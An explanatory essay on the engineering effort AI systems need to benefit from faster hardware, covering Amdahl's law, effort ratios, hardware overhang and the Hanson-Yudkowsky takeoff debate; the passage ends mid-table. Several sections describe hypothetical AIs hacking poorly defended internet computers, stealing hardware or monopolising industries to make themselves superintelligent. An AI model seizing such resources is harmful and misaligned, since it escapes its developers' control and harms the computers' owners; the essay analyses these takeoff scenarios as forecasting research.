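# How much engineering it takes for AI systems to use faster hardware

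## The question and how to measure it

AI systems need large amounts of computation to train and run. When hardware gets faster, the AI that runs on it does not automatically improve by the same amount. Engineers may first have to rewrite parts of the software, spread the work over more chips or find new algorithms. People who forecast AI progress disagree about how much work this takes compared with building the system in the first place, and about whether a capable AI could do it on itself with little effort.

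To get the full benefit of chips twice as fast as their old ones, engineers at an AI laboratory have to make the existing program run on the new chips, keep those chips busy, and find a way to turn the extra computation into better results. The last step is needed because a model that gives the same answers in half the time is no better at its job.

### From a faster chip to a better AI

Running the same program faster can take almost no engineering. If the new chip accepts the same instructions as the old one, engineers copy the program over and it runs faster. If the chip comes from another manufacturer, they may have to port the software, which means adapting a program written for one kind of hardware so that it runs, and runs fast, on another.

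Keeping the hardware busy is usually harder. Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a program achieves. Utilisation drops when the arithmetic units have to wait for data or for other chips. If the lab's program ran at 50% of the old chips' peak and runs at 25% of the new chips' doubled peak, it is no faster than before.

Much of the work of raising utilisation goes into kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Software tools can translate ordinary code into chip instructions automatically, but according to Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the result often needs orders of magnitude more instructions than a hand translation. Engineers therefore write the common kernels by hand. A model that relies on a new operation starts out slow because nobody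 has yet hand-written a kernel for that operation.

Programs also lose efficiency when they are spread over more chips. *Measuring Productivity on High Performance Computers* (Zelkowitz, Basili and colleagues, 2005) cites a program that used 92% of the power of 32 processors but 48% of the power of 128. Four times as many processors therefore did about 2.1 times as much useful work.

Manufacturers define utilisation differently, so their figures need to be compared with care. According to *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, Nvidia's figure measures use of the chip's processor blocks, while the figure from Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, measures arithmetic.

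Keeping a faster chip fully busy only provides more computation. To get better performance, the lab has to use that computation for something, such as training a larger model or letting the existing one reason for longer. In *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), the forecasting group AI Impacts asked how a general AI's performance would change if someone ran roughly the same algorithms on more hardware, and answered that it did not know. That answer predates today's large language models, but the page's point about measurement still holds. The same gain could look small or enormous depending on what one measures. If each doubling of hardware added twenty IQ points, growth on the IQ scale would be slow and logarithmic. Yet twenty points above the cleverest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve.

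### Why the kind of speed-up matters

Broadly, a hardware speed-up is any increase in usable computing power, whether from faster chips, more chips, more efficient arithmetic or faster memory. "Twice as fast" can describe several changes that require different engineering work.

A higher clock speed makes a chip take the same steps in less time. This requires the least change to software, though the gain shrinks if the memory cannot deliver data at the new pace. More parallel units, on one chip or across many, help only where programmers can divide the work into pieces that run at the same time, which for some tasks requires a different algorithm.

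Lower numerical precision is a less obvious source of speed. A chip can do more arithmetic per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, but a lab gets this speedup only if it converts its model to the shorter format and checks that the rounding errors do no harm. Faster memory helps a program that spends its time waiting for data, but does almost nothing for one limited by the speed of its arithmetic. Before the lab can estimate the engineering work, it has to find out which of these changes its new chips contain and which of them its program can use.

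### Creation effort, adaptation effort and the effort ratio

Creation effort is the skilled work, in person-years, that it took to build a system in the first place. Adaptation effort is the skilled work that an existing system needs before it benefits from a given hardware speed-up. Dividing the second quantity by the first, for each doubling of hardware speed, gives the effort ratio:

effort ratio = adaptation effort per doubling / creation effort

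Suppose a lab spent 500 person-years creating its system and needs 25 person-years to adapt it each time hardware speed doubles. The effort ratio is 5%. Adapting the system through ten doublings then takes 250 person-years, half the effort of creating it.

Suppose also that each adaptation captures a gain of only 1.6x out of the available 2x. After ten doublings, the hardware is 1,024 times as fast, but the system's total gain is 1.6^10, or about 110x. If each adaptation had captured 1.95x, the total would have been about 795x. An effort ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much gain the effort produced.

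Deciding what to count in each quantity takes some judgement. If the chip manufacturer writes the kernels and gives them away, the lab's own adaptation effort looks tiny, even though the manufacturer had to do the work. If engineers replace the main algorithm, it is debatable whether they adapted the old system or created a new one.

The work doesn't always end once the program runs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that after software is moved over from Nvidia hardware, engineers have to patch, tune and validate it again at every new version. A fair count of adaptation effort would include that upkeep.

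### Amdahl's law

One reason for capturing 1.6x instead of 2x is that faster hardware leaves parts of a program untouched. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on the old hardware. A share p of that time goes on work that the new hardware speeds up by a factor s, and the remaining share, 1 − p, goes on work that stays as slow as before. On the new hardware the job takes (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

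S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Saylor Academy, which provides free online courses, illustrates it with p = 0.95. Making that 95% of the job ten times faster gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 6.9x, and making it a hundred times faster gives 16.8x. S never exceeds 20, however large s becomes, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. If the job originally took twenty hours, that 5% would still take one hour.

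A single doubling still gives the lab 1.9x with p = 0.95, but the loss grows over repeated doublings. If this effect alone explained the 1.6x in the invented example, p would be 0.75. After the first doubling, the quarter of the original job that the hardware does not speed up would take 40% of the new running time. Without further engineering, a second doubling would then give 1.43x, a third 1.27x, and all ten together slightly less than 4x. To gain 1.6x every time, the engineers have to keep shrinking the part that the hardware does not speed up, which on this reading takes the 25 person-years per doubling.

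Amdahl (1967) made the argument without writing an equation. Data-management housekeeping, he observed, had made up about 40% of the instructions in production runs for a decade. He thought programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Because the housekeeping had to run in sequence, it alone would limit the speedup from parallel machines to five to seven times. He was more hopeful about doubling the hardware in a single machine, which might quadruple performance by the cost trends of his day. "The only difficulty is involved in knowing how to exploit this additional hardware," he wrote, adding that the bottlenecks would already be gone if they were easy to remove.

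The best-known reply is *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Gustafson pointed out that people with a bigger machine rarely run the same job on it. They enlarge the problem, for instance by using a finer grid in a physical simulation, and most of the added work runs in parallel. His group ran three simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors, with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to roughly 110x to 200x. The group reached 1,016x to 1,021x by letting the problems grow with the machine.

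Gustafson's alternative to Amdahl's law gives the speedup on N processors as S = s′ + p′N, where s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel shares of the running time on the parallel machine. With a serial share of 5% and 100 processors, it gives a speedup of about 95x, while Amdahl's law gives 16.8x.

The two formulas do not contradict each other, since Amdahl's holds the job constant and Gustafson's holds the running time constant. The choice between them matters for AI because a lab that uses faster chips to train a larger model in the same time, like Gustafson's users, avoids much of Amdahl's limit. But scaled speed-up measures the amount of work done, not how much better the larger model is.

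### Hardware overhang and takeoff

Forecasters care about the size of the adaptation effort largely because of two ideas about how advanced AI might arrive. Hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system could immediately use to become faster, more numerous or more capable. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software, so the first such system is probably soon followed by many more. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a time.

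Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, says the term has no consensus definition and suggests that the best candidate is how much the largest training runs could quickly grow. Writers also disagree about whether any overhang would be left by the time it mattered. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group, expected developers to have used it up by then.

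Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one years or decades. The effort ratio links takeoff to the overhang because it affects whether AI can use the overhang at once. If using idle chips takes 25 person-years of adaptation, the overhang is available only after somebody has done that work. Fifty engineers might need six months. An AI system that could do it over a weekend would nearly eliminate the delay, provided the work did not also depend on slow experiments.

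### The AI Impacts research list

AI Impacts' *Research topic* lists possible studies on hardware, software and AI that cover much of this problem. It starts from the idea that hardware and software can substitute for each other, since many tasks seem to be doable with either crude software on a lot of hardware or good software on less. One could then draw a curve through all the combinations that give equal performance, as economists draw indifference curves through bundles of goods that a buyer values equally.

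AI Impacts found this model plausible but listed ways it might fail. "Hardware" and "software" may not be measurable enough for given levels of each to produce consistent performance. The result may depend on the training data or on which kind of progress people make. The curves may also differ too much between problems to be worth reasoning about.

AI Impacts attached another caution to one of the proposed studies, and this one bears most directly on the effort ratio. Researchers can often measure the gain from slightly better hardware by running the same program on it. Such estimates become less valid as the difference in hardware grows, partly because software generally has to be designed to make use of the hardware it runs on. A smooth curve of substitution between hardware and software does not show that design work, which is the adaptation effort.

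The list gave a rough guess at how many hours each study would require and a rating of its value, with a warning not to take the ratings very seriously.

| Proposed study | Hours | Value out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for historical cases that pair modern hardware with early software, or the reverse | 80 | 7 |
| Solve a benchmark problem from, say, the 1980s with modern methods on hardware of that time | 2,000 | 9 |
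| Have people who know only the neural-network methods of the 1970s or 1980s work on modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
| Separate the effects of small hardware and software changes in existing performance records | 100 | 8 |
| Interview AI researchers about what drove the progress they saw | 20 | 7 |
| Look for applications whose hardware stayed constant and then jumped | 80 | 4 |

The search for sudden jumps in hardware is the study closest to the case of a lab getting new chips, but AI Impacts rated it lowest, expecting such jumps to be rare and hard to interpret. Most of the studies would measure how much hardware contributes to performance, but not how many hours engineers spent obtaining that contribution. The 1980s rerun would partly control for effort, since AI Impacts wanted the modern researcher to spend about as much effort as the original team had.

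AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015) suggested comparing versions of chess programs and estimating the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers. Its *Promising research projects* (2018) suggested measuring hardware's share of progress in one narrow field. *Measuring hardware overhang* later reported a test of this type on chess programs.

### Measures that come close

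The effort ratio appears to have no standard measure. The nearest equivalents come from supercomputing, where programmers have long had to convert programs written for one processor into programs for many. Zelkowitz and colleagues, who worked in a US defence research programme on supercomputer productivity, defined C as the total effort of writing a program for one processor and then making it parallel, divided by the effort of writing the one-processor version alone. C − 1 is therefore adaptation effort divided by creation effort. In an invented example, if the original took 100 hours and making it parallel took another 50, C is 1.5. If the parallel version runs eight times as fast, which is three doublings, the effort ratio is about 17% per doubling.

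Zelkowitz and colleagues also warned that such figures can easily be misleading. A badly written original program inflates the speed-up, and turning on the compiler's optimisation settings can often make a program two or three times as fast without any parallel programming.

Funk, Kepner and colleagues, in *A Relative Development Time Productivity Metric for HPC Systems*, divided speed-up by relative effort, which they estimated by comparing the length of the parallel program with that of the serial one. Their own results show a weakness in this proxy. Several programs in pMatlab, a parallel extension of the Matlab language, were both faster and shorter than the serial C versions. They were shorter because Matlab is a more compact language than C, but the proxy implies that making them parallel took negative effort.

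Researchers who move programs between makes of chip face the same difficulty. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (2016) calls it "a huge undertaking" to maintain a separate version for every platform, and notes that specialists had not agreed how to measure whether a program performs well across several. Rangel, Frontiere and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale*, moved a cosmology program with about 30,000 lines of Nvidia-specific code to a programming model that also covers AMD and Intel chips, using an automatic tool for much of the translation. Their final version scored 0.96 out of 1 for performance across the three makes. They described programmer productivity as "notoriously hard to measure" and instead calculated code divergence, which is 0 when all platforms share every line and 1 when they share none. Theirs was almost 0.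 Low divergence makes a program easier to maintain, but it doesn't measure how long the code took to write.

Evidence about the effort ratio is therefore mostly indirect. It has to come from cases where someone recorded part of the data needed to calculate it: how much an unchanged program gained from a faster machine, how many people worked on a port and for how long, or how quickly an AI system could write a fast kernel.

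## The case for a sudden gain from unused hardware, and the reply that it will be used up first

Some forecasters expect that a sufficiently capable AI will be able to use more hardware with almost no engineering work. They think the first such system will need only a small part of the world's computing hardware, will spread onto much of the rest within days, and will become far more powerful without anyone redesigning it. Their critics think developers will already be using that hardware by then, so there will be little left for the system to spread onto.

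The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this and related questions in blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

The argument for a sudden gain has four premises:

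1. The first capable AI needs far less hardware than already exists.
2. The AI or its owner can quickly obtain much of the rest.
3. Using the extra hardware takes little new design work.
4. The extra hardware makes the AI much more capable.

Premise 3 is about adaptation effort. The other premises matter because being able to use extra hardware with little engineering effort does little good if no extra hardware exists, the AI cannot get it, or it makes little difference.

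### Yudkowsky's version of the argument

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, imagined a moderately sophisticated AI running on a thousand processors. It can improve its own design, but so slowly that the changes it has already identified will take another fifty years. So it examines the machine code of operating systems and routers, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky added that the AI might also get a lot of computing power quickly by legal means, such as renting it.

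Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might speed up this AI's self-improvement only tenfold, so that fifty years of work would take five. This is a poor return on hardware, since 10,000x is about 13.3 doublings and each doubling therefore adds about 19% to the speed. The lab in the earlier invented example gained 60% per doubling, but it needed 25 person-years of work each time. Yudkowsky's AI needs almost none, so even a poor return is worth having.

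He also expected the gain to compound, because every later improvement to the AI's code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so would be more likely to lead to further improvements.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using what it has to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He illustrated it with k, a symbol from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

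For AI, a k below 1 would mean that reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it invests. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would gain it 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 along with the original million would raise the total gain only to 6.000003. If k were slightly above 1, growth would look like that of today's economy, a few per cent a year, and AI would gradually raise the rate. A k far above 1 would produce an explosion. Hardware matters most in the explosive case, because an AI could buy or steal access to orders of magnitude more of it without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky stressed that he did not mean the uranium pile as an argument by analogy.

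The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different terms in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a system's resistance to improvement its recalcitrance, and the skilled effort that goes into improving it optimisation power:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Halving recalcitrance speeds up progress as much as doubling the effort does. Recalcitrance includes the work of adapting a system to use more hardware. If idle hardware is plentiful and nobody has to redesign anything to use it, the next improvement requires little more than switching on more machines.

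In a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommended as an overview, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon put more weight on the number of AIs. They argued that if the software for general intelligence arrives late, AIs could copy themselves across a large stock of cheap hardware until they outnumbered people.

### Why copying a program takes almost no design work

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. To run a second copy, an operator loads the same file and program onto a second set of chips. If the chips are the same kind, the existing kernels work without changes. If they are a different kind, engineers have to port the software once for that kind, however many copies they run. Each copy works on its own task, so Amdahl's limit on speeding up a single job does not apply. The remaining work is mostly operational, such as supplying power, distributing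 tasks and replacing machines that fail.

The hardware that trained a model can usually run a very large number of copies of it. If training took C operations over T seconds, and one copy needs r operations a second, then:

number of copies = C / (T × r)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips performed about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If the finished model needs 4 × 10^11 operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and writes 100 tokens a second, one copy needs 4 × 10^13 operations a second. The lab can then run about 1.4 million copies if they keep the chips as busy as training did, or about 140,000 if they keep them only a tenth as busy. The lower figure may be more realistic, since chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

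These copies meet most of the argument's conditions, since the hardware exists, the lab already controls it, and using it takes little design work. It is harder to say whether 140,000 copies are much more capable than one. If a program cannot solve a problem, running it 140,000 times will not solve it either, unless the attempts differ in useful ways.

Yudkowsky thought that adding more minds was a poor substitute for making one larger. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, even though a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. A thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are not equal to one mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly. He accepted that numbers matter to some extent, since agriculture changed history by supporting a larger population, but he expected much more from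 enlarging a single mind.

Yudkowsky expected less from copying than from a single larger mind. This is a problem for the argument, because copying is the use of extra hardware that most clearly takes little design work. For today's AI, a larger mind requires engineers to train a larger model and divide it across more chips.

Yudkowsky's evidence that a larger mind would be much more capable came from biology. The human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. He reasoned that if intelligence grew only with the logarithm of processing power, such modest increases should not have made so much difference. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of hardware, because the brain's design also changed as it grew. He called such analogies fraught and thought the improvements in design had almost certainly mattered much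 more than the increase in size.

Yudkowsky also suspected a less obvious overhang in speed. Processors at the time performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. A brain that reacts in real time can therefore take only about a hundred steps one after another, and he thought it made up for this with massive parallelism. A well-designed AI on a midsize cluster might think much faster than a person even with less total computing power. One commenter objected that the brain's parallelism performs useful computation, much as a graphics chip's does. Even if Yudkowsky was right, nobody could use this overhang without first inventing the algorithm, so it supports a sudden gain from new design more than an easy gain from more hardware.

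### The objection that developers will already have used the slack

In 2014, participants in the online reading group on Bostrom's book objected that developers who can improve their AI by buying more computers have every reason to do so long before it reaches human level. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI that reads very fast would learn a great deal as soon as somebody gave it access to the internet. One participant asked why anyone would have a human-level AI that had not already read most of the internet while it was learning to read.

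The participant made the same point about hardware. If a project used very little, its owners could cheaply buy much more, and it would be surprising if they hadn't. Extra hardware can also partly make up for mediocre software, so developers whose programs are not yet good have a particularly strong reason to use a lot of it. An AI that appeared fully formed at human level would gain enormously from untapped hardware, but developers probably have to use every source of improvement they can find just to reach that level.

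Another comment in the group pointed out that an overhang can be used up only once. Hardware will probably keep improving after that, but this is true for every software project and gives no reason to expect AI in particular to take off.

How much slack remains depends on how much hardware the first capable AI already uses. The table below gives the total gain from expanding onto all existing hardware under two assumptions. One is Yudkowsky's guess, which works out to a 1.19x gain per doubling of hardware. The other is that output grows in proportion to hardware, as it might if copies work on separate tasks.

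| Share of existing hardware already in use by the AI | Doublings left | Gain at 1.19x per doubling | Gain if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.2x | 2x |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8x | 10x |
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.2x | 100x |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 10x | 10,000x |

If several laboratories compete, each may have a tenth of the hardware or less. Rivals are using the rest, so an AI that wants it has to outbid them or break in.

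AI Impacts described two possibilities without saying which was more likely. The first AI to match a human worker's value for money might be a mass of hardware that costs a thousand times as much as a person and does a thousand people's work. Or the first roughly human-like AI might run on much less hardware, and immediately adding more might then produce something well beyond human ability. The critics' objection is a reason to expect the expensive version first.

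Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose disagreement with Yudkowsky is covered in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, makes the objection more general. He argues that before AI reaches human level, developers can use scale, speed and copying to make up for what it does badly. By the time those weaknesses are gone, AI will have had these advantages for years. Christiano therefore expects economic growth to speed up visibly along the way, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

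Hanson based his case for gradual progress on how tools improve. He imagined a firm called UberTool that planned to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, over and over, until it could dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computer tools, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

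Hanson's explanation also applies to hardware, though he was not discussing it there. If AI improves through thousands of small insights, each one makes a little more hardware worth using, and many firms buy that hardware as they go, so a large idle stock never suddenly becomes useful to one of them. Yudkowsky attributed a similar view to Hanson, in which the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the economy's thinking, and their share grows as they get cheaper. He noted that Hanson had not confirmed this.

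Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to discussing hardware when Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky suggested adding exclusivity, since many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. Hanson revised his list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions, and the published version includes resources that are worth much more than it takes to grab and defend them. But he still did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage over time than human teams do.

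Another objection is that idle hardware might exist but be worth little. According to the LessWrong post *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, each doubling of hardware tends to increase capability by the same amount. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s, and many years later added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about four thousand times as large, but the benefit felt about the same because each upgrade doubled the machine's memory. By this rule, ten doublings of idle hardware are worth ten ordinary upgrades. If upgrades normally come every two years, an AI that got all ten at once would jump twenty years ahead, which is sudden but not obviously explosive.

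However, the rule depends on how one measures capability, as the earlier IQ example showed. It also rests partly on one user's impressions of two upgrades, which are weak evidence about AI. AI Impacts also considered the case in which performance grows faster than hardware. If each doubling of hardware multiplied useful output by 2.2, for example, a system that cost 64 times as much as a human would do the work of about 113 humans.

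### The reply that a late insight could open up idle hardware

Developers cannot use up hardware that they do not yet know how to use. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that the right theory could produce a huge and sudden jump. A participant in the reading group similarly suggested that the correct algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until someone gets it right. But the participant also saw that this leaves unexplained why the algorithm should arrive so suddenly. Another comment was that late insights of this kind seem to be rare on a large scale and could be predicted for any project.

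Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a detailed version of the late-insight view. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he discusses "brain-like" AI, a different kind of system that he expects to come after today's large language models. In 2025 he guessed that a human-level AI of this kind would need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming card, even for training. He also guessed that, once the approach had done anything impressive, it would take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasted this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which by his account puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

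Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but helps them less in going beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding from scratch, so whatever got it that far should take it further. He compared it to AlphaZero, a game program that learned by playing against itself. In his account, the hard part was reaching the level of a skilled human, and going well beyond it took very little extra work. As evidence that a fairly simple algorithm of this kind exists, he cited the human brain, whose design has to fit into about 25,000 genes along with that of the rest of the body.

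Byrnes also answered Christiano's objection. He argued that a gradualist can claim developers will use up any one advantage early, but can't claim this about every advantage, because some part of progress has to come slowly. Some ingredient would have to keep AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments while still letting it do impressive things, and Byrnes could not see what that would be. Hanson's thousands of small insights are one candidate. Byrnes considered a similar possibility but set it aside because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, so much of the disagreement depends on whether it does.

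His hardware estimate depends heavily on his own views about what the brain computes. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so a model with a one-byte number for each would need 100 terabytes of memory. A gaming card has a few tens of gigabytes, so storing the model would take thousands of cards. Another reader asked whether an algorithm so different from today's would run well on existing AI chips. If it needed new ones, the hardware already in the world's data centres would not be an overhang for it.

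If Byrnes is right, the first capable AI will need far less hardware than exists, and developers will have left the rest unused because they lacked the algorithm. He still expects the algorithm to need work before it can use more hardware. He thinks researchers will spend a few months speeding it up and spreading it over more chips, since otherwise each training run would take a year. He expects them to do this early, while the approach still seems unimportant, which is partly why he expects the later expansion to be fast.

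### The reply that training chips become free

A sudden gain could also happen without a missed insight. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, points out that building an AI may take much more computing power than running it. Even if developers used every chip they could get for training, those chips would then be free to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. The copies calculation describes this situation. Here, the objection that developers would already have bought the hardware helps the argument, because the more chips they bought for training, the more copies they can run.

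But every earlier model also freed its training chips when training ended. If last year's model could already run as 100,000 copies, the gain from this year's model is only that the copies are slightly better. The lab may also want the chips to serve customers or train the next model, in which case they won't be idle.

A sudden gain is still possible if a slightly better AI can do something very different with the same hardware. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that intelligence probably has thresholds of this kind. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but too fast for other animals to adapt to. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. There seems to be plenty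 of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

In that case, though, the hardware is idle only because the AI has done the research that frees it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats such research as a possible source of accelerating progress, even if the amount of hardware stays the same.

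The supplement was responding to some people worried about AI who had favoured developing it as fast as possible. They reasoned that the smartest systems would then always need most of the world's hardware, so no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving quickly. According to the supplement, he then undermined it by rushing to build far more hardware. Its main objection is that faster development would not help anyone learn how to make AI systems care about what their designers want.

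### The reply that an AI could get hardware its developers could not

Developers may leave hardware unused because they cannot afford it or have no right to use it. A capable AI might be able to earn the money or hack into the hardware. According to the forum post *Why AI may not foom*, there is a serious risk that the first successful general AI would quickly monopolise many industries or hack many computers on the internet, then use the computing power to make itself superintelligent.

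One participant in the reading group thought a sudden gain from unused hardware would matter for a project run by a few people in a basement, but not for a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have the resources. The size of the project matters less if the extra hardware is stolen than if it is bought, since even a rich developer does not normally run its AI on other people's computers.

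An AI that rents data-centre chips of the type it already runs on can load more copies of itself with little further work. The internet's poorly defended computers would be much harder to use, because they include home computers, office servers and routers, with different processors and limited memory. Many could not hold a large model, and an AI that divided one copy among them would have to send intermediate results over connections far slower than those inside a data centre. To get much benefit from these computers, the AI would need new software and might need a different algorithm.

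Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of work in *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that brains had not run into logarithmic returns to processing power on the way to human intelligence, and he expected the same for an AI, provided that whoever writes its software is at least as good at exploiting additional computing power as natural selection was at adapting brains. He contrasted the roughly five million years natural selection had with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The AI would have to do any comparable redesign in those five minutes, unless it could already use the hardware as it stood.

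## The case that hardware gains have to be engineered for

Programmers who specialise in making software fast rarely write about takeoff, but their work is relevant to premise 3, that using extra hardware takes little new design work. They find that a program often gets only a small part of the benefit of newer hardware until somebody adapts it. They date this problem to about 2005. Before then, most programs ran faster on new hardware without being changed.

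### Why programs used to speed up on their own

In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), Herb Sutter, a software architect at Microsoft, wrote for programmers who had come to expect each new processor to make their existing applications faster. He called this arrangement a free lunch. *TANSTAAFL* (2005), a blog post summarising his article, lists three sources of the gains over the previous thirty years: higher clock speeds, more efficient execution of instructions, and larger caches. A cache is a small, fast memory beside the processor that holds recently used data. All three helped sequential programs, which do one thing after another, without programmers having to change their code.

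*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), the opening lecture of an MIT course on making software fast, illustrates the rise in clock speed with Apple computers sold at similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 MHz, or a million clock ticks a second. The Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 ran at 1.8 GHz, a clock speed 1,800 times as high, or almost eleven doublings. The two machines had different types of processor, so an Apple II program would have needed porting to run on the G5. But a program written for one Intel PC generally ran faster on the next one without changes, so its effort ratio was close to zero.

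Programmers therefore had little reason to tune programs by hand. One who spent two years making a program twice as fast could often have got the same result by waiting for a new processor. Leiserson quotes the computer scientist Michael Jackson's first rule of program optimisation, "Don't do it."

Clock speeds could rise without chips overheating because each generation of transistors was smaller and ran at a lower voltage. Kogge (2014) said in a conference talk that this ended in 2004, when voltages stopped falling and chips began to produce more heat than cheap cooling could remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. One example in Leiserson's lecture is a 2011 Intel chip with six cores, each running at 3.3 GHz.

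A sequential program uses one core however many the chip has. Sutter warned that two 3 GHz cores are therefore worth less than one 6 GHz core. To use the second core, a programmer has to divide the work and make sure the cores never change the same data at once. Even then, Amdahl's law limits the gain. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, noted that mainstream developers had been able to ignore parallel programming for thirty years and would now have to make major changes.

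Some programs adapted easily to multicore processors. A web server can handle a different visitor on each core, much as copies of an AI model can work on separate tasks. The automatic speedups from new hardware ended mainly for programs that have to finish a single job faster.

### The matrix-multiplication example

Leiserson's lecture also shows how much speed can go unused when a program hasn't been adapted to the hardware. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, repeats the example with somewhat different timings. It argues that most future gains in computing will have to come from better software, algorithms and hardware design, because transistors cannot get much smaller.

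The task is to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices. To get each number in the result, the computer multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the other, then adds up the products. The whole task takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.

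Leiserson ran it on a rented Amazon server with two Intel chips of nine cores each. The server's peak speed is 836 billion operations a second, at which it would finish in about 0.16 seconds. A plain Python program took almost six hours. He then improved the program in nine steps, all on the same machine:

| Version | What the programmer had to know | Seconds | Gain from step | Total speed-up | Share of peak |
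|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | The formula for multiplying matrices | 21,042 | – | 1x | 0.00075% |
| Java | A language that the machine translates as it runs | 2,387 | 8.8x | 9x | 0.007% |
| C | A language that a compiler translates beforehand | 1,156 | 2.1x | 18x | 0.014% |
| Reordered loops | How the matrices are laid out in memory | 178 | 6.5x | 118x | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | Which compiler setting to choose | 54.6 | 3.3x | 385x | 0.3% |
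| Parallel loops | Which loops can safely run on many cores | 3.04 | 18x | 6,921x | 5.4% |
| Tiling | How to reuse data while it is in the cache | 1.79 | 1.7x | 11,772x | 9.2% |
| Divide and conquer | How to fit the work to several caches at once | 1.30 | 1.4x | 16,197x | 12.6% |
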